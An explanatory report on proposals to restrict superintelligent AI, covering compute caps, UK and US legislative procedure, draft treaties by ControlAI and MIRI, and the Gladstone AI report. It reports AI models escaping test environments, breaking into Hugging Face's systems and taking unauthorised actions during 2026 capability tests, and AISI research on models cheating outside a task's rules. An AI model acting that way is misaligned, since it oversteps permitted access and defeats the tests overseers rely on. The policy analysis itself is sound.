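# Proposals to restrict superintelligent AI, and how advocacy groups bring them before governments

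## What would be restricted, and how outside documents enter government

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability across most domains. Several companies are openly trying to build it. Since 2023, campaign groups, research institutes and some AI companies have drafted treaties, bills and reports to limit or ban this work, and taken them to legislators and ministers, mostly in the United Kingdom and the United States.

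A newly finished draft of this kind has no official standing. Officials may receive it and do nothing, or they may take it up by quoting it, recommending it or introducing it as a bill. The document has policy influence only if it leads them to decide something they would not otherwise have decided. These outcomes are easy to confuse because a bill with dozens of supporters in Parliament can look like policy even though it may be far from becoming policy.

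### Why the definition is in dispute

The everyday definition works badly in a statute because "human ability" could mean that of an average adult, of the best expert in each field or of a whole research institute. AI systems are also uneven, far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, so when one passes "most domains" depends on who draws up the list. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told Parliament in December 2025 that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence and about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people in every domain), but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

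Some drafters define artificial superintelligence (ASI) by the harm it could do instead of comparing it with humans. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, did this in the bill it wrote for the UK Parliament. According to Mondaq (2026), which publishes lawyers' briefings, the bill defines ASI as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. ControlAI had worked on a different wording a few months earlier. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Under the bill's wording, a hacking tool with no wider intelligence could qualify if it could disable the police and the armed forces. A system that outdid every living scientist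 would not qualify if it could not resist the authorities.

### Four things a law can restrict

Computing power is the easiest to count. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed for training as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just under 10²⁵, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk and adds extra duties. A company knows the figure roughly before training starts, so a regulator can step in beforehand. But the figure is an imperfect proxy for ability, because better algorithms get the same ability out of fewer operations.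 A fixed threshold therefore lets through stronger models every year.

People worry about what AI systems can do, but restricting an ability requires testing for it, usually after the developer has built the system, and tests can mislead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, has studied models that "cheat" by going outside a task's scope or breaking its stated rules. Its research suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect, according to Mondaq. Partly for this reason, drafters try to restrict precursors, the resources or skills thought to lead towards superintelligence. They have to choose how far back to go, and could go as far as ordinary chips and ordinary programming, since both contribute.

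A law can also forbid attempts to build superintelligence, whatever equipment people use. Supporters of this approach like to cite embryo research. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, a peer recalled that Baroness Warnock's committee had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos long before laboratories could come near it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The comparison helps only partly, because a limit in days is easier to check than a team's aim. To show that a team is aiming at superintelligence rather than a better coding assistant, a prosecutor would need internal documents and testimony, since the daily work may look much the same.

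Restrictions can also apply to deployment, the release or use of a finished system. UK rules so far apply mainly at this stage. In an exchange republished on Westminster Brief, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were insufficient, and the minister pointed to regulations that apply "at the point of use" and to powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The kill-switch amendment mentioned above would have gone further by letting a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, as Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes. Operators would have had to install the equipment for this and rehearse using it, and could have challenged an order in the High Court. Rules on deployment leave laboratory work largely unrestricted, which appeals to developers but is a serious gap for anyone who thinks the danger begins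 during training and testing.

### Duration, territory and force

A pause, or moratorium, halts development until a set date or until stated conditions are met. A ban has no end date, and only a new legal act can lift it. When a dated pause runs out, development resumes unless legislators act again. A pause with a condition that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. According to Mondaq's summary, the US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would do both, banning ASI and halting development more generally until the country has safety regulations.

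National law binds people and companies within one country's reach, while an international agreement binds states, which need a way to check that the others comply (verification). When the UK's Cabinet Office rejected emergency shutdown powers in 2026, it gave the usual objection to acting alone, that blocking access at home would not stop others from developing or misusing the systems elsewhere. Supporters of national bans mostly accept this objection and write a duty to seek international agreement into their bills.

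Proposals differ, finally, in whether their limits are binding. A binding limit is backed by law or treaty and carries penalties, while a voluntary commitment is backed only by the reputation of whoever made it. PauseAI UK (2026), the British branch of a network that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development (work on the most capable general-purpose systems), gives an example in evidence to Parliament. Google DeepMind did not give AISI access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release, and PauseAI UK coordinated a letter on the companies' safety commitments that over 60 British politicians signed. No regulator could fine the company, because there was no law to enforce.

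### The channels into government

Outside groups have seven usual ways in. Most of them oblige the recipient to do very little.

| Channel | What it consists of | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned report | An official body pays outsiders to study a question it has set | Honour the contract; no duty to follow the advice |
| Committee evidence | A written submission to a legislative inquiry, or answers given in person | In the House of Commons, consider every submission; no duty to publish it or agree |
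| Consultation response | An answer to questions that a department or agency has published | In the UK, weigh responses conscientiously before deciding; in the US, answer significant comments on a proposed rule |
| Private briefing | A meeting or memo for a legislator, minister or official | Nothing |
| Model bill or amendment | Legislative text that a group offers to a legislator | Nothing, until a legislator proposes it and the chamber's procedure begins |
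| Open letter | A public appeal with signatures | Nothing |
| Placed staff | A secondment or fellowship inside a department or a legislator's office | Supervise the person; no duty to take their advice |

Submitting evidence to a committee involves the most procedure, though anyone may do it. According to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), committees use submissions to prepare questions for witnesses, often choose those witnesses from the people who submitted evidence, and publish most of what they accept. They list every contributor at the back of the report. A campaign group can therefore truthfully say that Parliament published its evidence, even if no MP found it persuasive. The committee cannot make anyone act on its report, though the government should reply within two months.

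In one recent inquiry, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, took written evidence on AI regulation until 5 September 2025. UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* records that the committee questioned regulators, executives from Google, Meta and Microsoft, and finally Narayan between January and February 2026. Its report called for a new AI bill, a central demand in the large body of evidence it had received. But when Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the report later that year, the government's decision had not changed and the country still had no comprehensive AI law.

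Groups often combine channels. PauseAI UK sent evidence to the committee examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting essential services, and included draft amendments that an MP could copy as written. One would have cut the interval between ministerial reports on the law from five years to two. Another would have required the national incident-response team to pass details of failures involving machine learning to AISI within 72 hours.

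A commissioned report has an advantage because officials asked for it, but someone still has to raise it with ministers or in parliament. The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Westminster Brief, a peer cited the second edition in the Lords on the day it appeared and asked the minister to set up an expert working group on the pace of progress. This put the report on the parliamentary record and before a minister, which publication alone had not done.

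Open letters are the least formal channel. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government did not have to reply to the letter, but it does respond to petitions on Parliament's website that reach 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers a debate at 100,000. One such petition, on international coordination over superintelligence, had 63 signatures at the time recorded on UK Parliament's page.

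Private briefings and placed staff leave the thinnest public trail, so outsiders find influence through them the hardest to confirm or rule out.

### How a private member's bill moves or stalls

In the UK, ministers introduce almost all the bills that become law. A legislator who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill. Each session, a ballot gives 20 MPs the right to introduce one, with priority for debating time. Any MP may also "present" a bill without a speech. The remaining route in the Commons is the Ten Minute Rule. UK Parliament's *Motion for leave set down for consideration (House of Commons)* explains that on Tuesdays and Wednesdays one MP may ask the House for leave to bring in a bill, and that by convention the MP and one opponent speak for up to ten minutes each. The party whips allocate the slots.

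The slot is attractive because it comes straight after question time, when the chamber is busy. At this stage the MP needs only a title, not a printed bill. If nobody objects, the House grants leave to introduce the bill without a vote, so a statement that "the Commons allowed the bill" may mean only that no one in the chamber objected.

The MP then names a Friday for second reading, the debate on principle, where most such bills stop. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) sets out the obstacles. These bills share 13 Fridays a session, about 65 hours, and ballot bills have priority on the first seven. Only the first bill on the day's list is sure of a debate. Speeches have no time limit, so one or two opponents can talk until 2.30pm, when the debate stops and must wait for another Friday, often months away. Supporters can force a decision with a closure motion, but at least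 100 MPs must vote for it on a day when most are in their constituencies.

At 2.30pm the clerk reads out the titles of the bills the House has not reached. A bill can then pass second reading without debate if no one objects. A single shout of "Object", often from the government's side, postpones it again. In one list on Westminster Brief, five bills in a row were objected to and moved to five successive Fridays.

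A bill that survives goes to a committee, which normally handles one private member's bill at a time and usually cannot call witnesses. If the bill would spend public money, the committee cannot consider its clauses until the House passes a money resolution, which only the government can propose. A bill that sets up a body to monitor AI development would almost certainly need one. Opponents can try again to talk the bill out at report stage, and the Lords must then pass it too. Any bill without royal assent at the end of the session falls unless it is carried over. UK Parliament's *Carrying bills over to another session* notes that ministers can propose this for their own bills, but private members cannot do so for theirs. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was carried over in 2026.

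Of 2,516 private members' bills introduced between 2010 and 2024, 110 became law, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. Success rates differ greatly by route. The session figures in the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)* add up to 83 successes from 220 ballot bills and 5 from 806 Ten Minute Rule bills. None of the 254 Ten Minute Rule bills introduced after the 2019 election succeeded. The bills that pass tend to be modest. Two of the four Commons bills that had become law by 6 January 2026, in the session then running, concerned dogs, according to Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2026).

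MPs still use the procedure because a blocked bill can prompt a government to act. In 2018 the MP Christopher Chope blocked a private member's bill against "upskirting" (taking photographs under someone's clothing without consent), and ministers then introduced their own bill.

### How a bill moves or lapses in Congress

An American legislator can introduce a bill without anyone's permission and can take the text from anywhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Sources of Legislative Proposals* (2008) lists advocacy and lobby groups among the ordinary sources of legislation. A bill's introduction is therefore weak evidence of support, since it shows only that one member was willing to introduce it.

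The bill then goes to the committee or committees with authority over its subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* notes that committees do not formally consider every bill they receive. A bill can sit in committee indefinitely without a hearing or a vote. If a committee sends it on, party leaders largely decide whether it reaches the floor. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate until a supermajority, normally 60 of the 100 senators, votes to end it. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president.

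A bill must complete all these steps within one Congress, which lasts two years. Unfinished bills lapse when it ends, and a sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the text and start again at committee. The Congress that opened in January 2025 ends on 3 January 2027.

### The test incidents of summer 2026

Sponsors of several proposals cite a run of incidents that AI companies began to disclose in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with safeguards lowered, and they escaped the closed test environment through a flaw in another firm's software, looking for secret information that would help them in the test (Metz, *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*). On 30 July Anthropic, which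 makes the Claude models, reported three cases. Its assessment in September found that a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet, although testers had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic engaged METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate. On 4 August AISI disclosed a separate case, in which testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Meta and Google later confirmed intrusions by their models. The causes differed, and none of the cases involved a system able to overpower a government, but all of them happened during testing, where a rule that covered only deployment would not have applied.

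## Draft treaties: from a cap on computing power to a halt led by the United States and China

A rule on training applies before there is a finished system to test or release. Three draft treaties would set a limit at this stage by forbidding any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. They differ on who should enforce the limit and what else states would have to prohibit to make it effective.

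### The compute cap of 2023

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wrote the oldest of the three, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), while working at the AI company Conjecture. It sets two thresholds. Above the "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ operations, states would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems, including military ones. Between that and a "danger threshold" of 10²¹, developers would have to show that they had safeguards, such as outside audits and forecasts of dangerous abilities. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of the computing power used, so a developer who built either with less computing power would still break the treaty.

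The draft provides little enforcement. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate over an inspection agency. The treaty would take effect after two ratifications, and a member could leave on six months' notice. Because better algorithms weaken any fixed cap, Miotti's draft would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, which they would expect to lower over time. The future agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely.

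### Two governments in charge

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a much fuller draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, each with a commentary.

Article I bars states from taking part in ASI development and requires them to stop any domestic work that "materially" advances towards it. Article II defines ASI as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test whether an AI meets this definition, so under the agreement the authorities presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission was trying to build ASI. They do not have to prove what the team intended.

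Under Article III, the United States and China would run the coalition. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Other member states would have much less say. The drafters defend this arrangement on practical grounds. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Other governments would have a reason to join because only members could operate large groups of AI chips.

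Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for its nuclear plants. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect the plants under an agreement that also includes the United States.

### The limits on training

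Article IV sets different rules for training runs of different sizes.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report; inspectors can see the code and data; US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, on site; only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

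The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The limits are deliberately low to leave a margin of safety, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. For comparison, training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Some critics would prefer to stop development only when the danger is closer. The proposal argues that a late halt would be harder to police, because once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains models.

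The rule on further training covers existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had released many of them for anyone to download. Miotti's ban on possession would have required governments to recover those copies. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep running them and try only to prevent large modifications.

### How long sixteen chips would need

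Governments cannot enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. Article V therefore requires members to register any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to few private individuals. Members would have 120 days to submit a register of locations and serial numbers, and would update it every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Companies would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely.

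The threshold is 16 chips so that an unregistered group would be too slow to break the cap. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision that developers use to save time. Training uses perhaps half of that, so 16 chips manage 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Reaching the cap of 10²⁴ operations would take 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

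The same chips would reach 10²², where monitoring begins, in about a week, and 10²³, the limit on further training of older models, in 73 days. The two-year barrier therefore hinders someone training a new model from scratch much more than someone further training an older one. A very large data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the cap in under three hours, so the authors want monitors at such sites from the first day.

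### Hidden chips

An appendix to the agreement gives a slower timetable than the 120-day deadline in Article V. Authorities would locate groups of more than 10,000 chips on day 1, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100, but would need up to two years for the rest. A group of 100 H100s can reach the cap in 117 days, so someone with slightly fewer could finish a forbidden run long before the authorities found the chips.

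A state could try to evade the treaty by building a secret site, but Scher and colleagues argue that large sites are hard to hide. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. Inspectors could also visit other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. Investigators would compare declared chip stocks with manufacturers' sales records and interview the technicians who install cooling systems. Informants could report violations and claim asylum abroad.

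Smaller sites are harder to find. The authors think a site with 10,000 chips is probably easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for 100 hidden sites with 1,000 chips each, and each site could reach the cap in 12 days.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given while the agreement was still in draft, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories do all the critical work. Under Article VI, monitors would track each chip from the factory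 to a registered site, and production would stop wherever they could not do this. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. China's own chip industry complicates this, as the authors acknowledge, but China would be a founding member.

### Telling permitted use from forbidden training

Members could continue running existing models, which is called inference. Under Article VII, inspectors would need to tell whether chips were being used for inference or training. One method is to allow only slow connections between groups of chips. This would make large training runs impractical, because the groups work on different data and must exchange updates to the model after every step. Inference would still be possible because it needs far less communication. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work and compare the results. If no method gave enough assurance,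 the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Scher said this research was at an early stage and that advances in distributed training could make the slow cables ineffective. Chips that report on their own use would be more convenient, but state-backed engineers might tamper with them. Scher and colleagues expect a secure version to take two to five years to develop, so at first people would have to do much of the checking on site.

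Companies and armed forces would find this intrusive. A developer would have to show its code and training data to foreign officials, and a military data centre could fall under the agreement even if it had nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues point out that the US nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. They would let sensitive sites rely more on automatic instruments and admit fewer foreign officials. But a suspicious rival would most want to see these sites, and Scher and colleagues concede that unequal treatment might make the agreement look unfair.

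The permission to keep running old models is based on a judgement in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Later evidence has weakened that judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, summarised an investigation by METR, the outside evaluator, into how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Scher and colleagues had said that once models could do such research, governments would need to control inference too, which requires more invasive checks than their draft provides.

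### The ban on research

Article VIII of the agreement covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spread training across unmonitored sites, or produce better AI chips. The technical body would classify each topic as controlled or banned. Scientists could continue controlled research under supervision, but members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal.

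The authors call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because research would still drive progress if only computing power were capped. They add that this progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

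Enforcement would focus on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments could also pay them to do other work, much as an international centre gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work after the Cold War.

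The paper acknowledges that a few researchers with widely available hardware might be enough to develop a new approach. Such a project would be much harder to detect, and Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. The legal position is also uncertain in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled the question.

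Critics also fear that powers to track researchers and chips would help authoritarian governments. The authors accept this risk but consider it smaller than the alternative. They argue that if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

### What a fixed cap allows as algorithms improve

The size of the erosion problem depends on how fast algorithms improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the results of many tests on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. They then used data on each model's training to separate gains due to more computing power from gains due to better software, as the research group Epoch AI explains. They estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Scher and colleagues had used an older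 estimate of three times.

Suppose governments fix the cap at 10²⁴ operations and the research ban fails completely. After *n* years, a training run at the cap achieves what would have taken 10²⁴ × 6ⁿ operations at the start, and matching the strongest model the cap originally allowed takes only 10²⁴ ÷ 6ⁿ operations.

| Years after the start | What the cap allows, in operations at starting efficiency | Operations needed to match the original cap | Time on 16 H100s |
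|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days |

By the third year, a developer could match the original cap with a training run too small to require reporting, on chips that would not have to be registered. At the slower rate, this would take a little over four years. Both figures assume that an average measured on leading models also holds for small training runs, which it may not.

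On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations, many of them far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If a cap of 10²⁴ operations had begun that month and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, by the end of 2029 the cap would allow the equivalent of more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations with 2026 algorithms. Developers could then train models at least as strong as those Claude models under a cap up to a hundred times below the computing power they had used.

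Anthropic said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that later ones would be much bigger, according to a note by the programmer Willison (2025). Kaplan's statement suggests that most models released in the following year stayed below that mark, while their abilities rose sharply.

Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that companies compare models by pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text after its first phase of training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who preferred this to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Kaplan objected that later training can make a model much more capable without changing the score. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3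 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's index of abilities (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting later training towards their limits, but their cap still becomes less effective over time unless the research ban works or the technical body keeps lowering the cap.

### Inspections and the use of force

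Article X would let a member that suspects a hidden site request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Both countries would have to approve the inspection team, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

The voting rule considerably weakens inspections. The council acts by consensus, and the United States and China would be its first members, so each could refuse an inspection on its own territory. As a fallback, their intelligence services would continue to monitor each other and would receive everything the technical body learned. Satellites can show that a building uses a lot of power, but not what its chips are doing.

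Article XI would require an accused government to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could then demand closer monitoring, order the country to give up chips, or call for sanctions.

Article XII goes further by authorising "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member could take them if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build ASI in violation of the limits, including against countries that had never signed. It should try measures such as sanctions first, except in an emergency. It would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each action afterwards, but the consensus rule would again let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

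The authors say that arms-control agreements usually leave such threats unspoken, and that stating them strengthens deterrence. They cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The legal basis is contestable because the draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. A country outside the agreement would also not have promised to accept a strike peacefully.

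### How the halt would end

The agreement has no end date. The technical body would test new models to see whether the limits needed changing (Article XIII), and the council could amend the text by consensus (Article XIV). Members would hold a review conference every three years.

None of the fifteen articles states when the halt should end. Scher and colleagues discuss this only in the accompanying paper, where they suggest that researchers should first have spent years successfully solving alignment problems (how to make an AI's goals match human interests) and agreed on which methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build ASI. They expect this could take decades. As drafted, the agreement lasts until the council chooses to change it, which makes it a ban, although they describe their aim as preventing "premature"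 development.

A member could withdraw under Article XV with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its registered chips and chipmaking equipment, and it could still face protective action afterward. These conditions are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's departure from the NPT, which sanctions failed to reverse. A government determined to leave would have a strong reason to keep its chips, and the authors acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips, but leave these out of the draft.

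### The treaty published with the book

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which shares much of its wording with the MIRI agreement, including the training limits and the provisions on military force, but provides for different institutions.

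| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Yearly conference; agency to be negotiated | Council of 15 states, mostly by majority vote | United States and China, by consensus |
| Challenge inspections | Rules to be negotiated | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Mid-sized training runs | National regulation from 10²¹ | Agency approval from 10²²; silence for 30 days counts as a yes | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors from 10²² |
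| Unregistered chips | No figure | Up to 16 H100s | Up to 16 H100s |
| Research | No general ban | Any work that makes frontier models better or cheaper, and AI beyond machine learning | Work that would materially advance towards ASI or undermine verification |
| Notice to withdraw | 6 months | 12 months, giving up chips | 12 months, giving up chips |

The book's council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority could send inspectors into the United States or China over that country's objection. This removes the biggest weakness in the MIRI version, but it also makes both governments unlikely to accept the proposal. Scher and colleagues say their own design reflects the existing distribution of power.

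That design would disadvantage other countries. In the book's version, an international agency would keep the details of a training run confidential unless it found a violation. Under the MIRI agreement, a French or South Korean developer planning a mid-sized run would have to show its code to American and Chinese officials, and either government could refuse permission.

Neither figure for unregistered chips is settled. The book suggested a limit of eight chips, which Scher also used in a talk in August 2025. Halving the limit would double the time needed to reach the cap, but governments would then have to look for smaller groups of chips.

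### What arms control can and cannot show

Almost every article comes with a historical precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made countries scrap warships they already had, much as a cap below the current state of the art would ban training runs that companies already do. A 1974 treaty set a numerical threshold, limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A protocol on blinding lasers banned a kind of weapon in advance. Scher and colleagues say these examples show that such rules are possible, but not that they would work for AI.

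In the August talk, Scher listed several reasons why the comparison is imperfect. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI. A more useful AI system is also more dangerous, whereas states can partly separate nuclear power from bombs. Most people already regard chemical and biological weapons as dangerous, but there is no such agreement about AI.

The money at stake is larger too. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer when the market for them was worth around $10 billion, and Scher contrasted this with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The size of a market and the value of a company are different measures, but the gap is so wide that the basic point probably holds.

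Scher also sees one helpful difference from nuclear weapons. They give an advantage to the country that has them, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would also threaten the country that built it. This danger gives governments a reason to stop only if they believe in it, because a government that expected to control the system would see an enormous advantage in building it first.

Nuclear verification has a mixed record. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. States might similarly agree to monitor large data centres but leave out the research ban because it is hard to check, even though the cap would not last without it.

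### No government has taken it up

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about ASI to agree to a halt, and that the political will did not exist. They hope leaders will act once they understand the risk, and they propose smaller steps in the meantime. The two countries might begin by setting up hotlines and pledging not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on essential infrastructure such as power grids. Later they would exchange confidential lists of data centres and warn each other before large training runs, and binding limits would come only after that.

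By the authors' own reasoning, the delay would weaken a treaty, because chips spread and algorithms improve while diplomats build trust. A cap of 10²⁴ agreed several years from now would permit much stronger models than the same cap would have in 2025. The authors say negotiators could choose a different number, but a lower cap would mean finding smaller groups of chips.

In July 2026 the agreement appeared in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated that the political will was missing. No government appears to have endorsed the text or opened negotiations on it.

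## Reports that officials commissioned or read: Gladstone AI's action plan and "AI 2027"

The US State Department paid a small company, Gladstone AI, to write a report on the dangers of advanced AI, whereas no government had asked for the draft treaties. The resulting plan, delivered in 2024, included a legal limit on the computing power used to train AI models. A year later, Vice President JD Vance said he had read "AI 2027", a scenario about superintelligence that its authors had written on their own initiative.

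### How Gladstone got its contract

Gladstone had four staff and ran technical briefings on AI for government employees. Two of its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had been briefing US officials since 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many of those officials agreed the risks were serious but told the brothers another department was responsible. In late 2021 the company reached the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on nuclear, chemical and biological threats. After further briefings, the bureau invited bids in October 2022 for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

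Officials commissioned the action plan after Gladstone AI had spent months persuading them that its subject was their responsibility, whereas a commission usually suggests that officials raised the question themselves. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat, in *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, that security agencies often commission such reports when they lack the expertise, and that Gladstone was a neutral source with no outside funding. But Gladstone did have a commercial interest, since parts of the plan urge the government to spend heavily on educating officials about AI.

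Nobody outside the government knows whether the report served the purpose the bureau commissioned it for. The State Department did not reply when TIME asked what it had decided about monitoring AI.

### Two hundred conversations

In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) describe thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people. They spoke to American, British and Canadian officials, cloud companies, AI safety organisations and security specialists, and had formal and informal contacts at the leading AI companies. They delivered the plan on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March.

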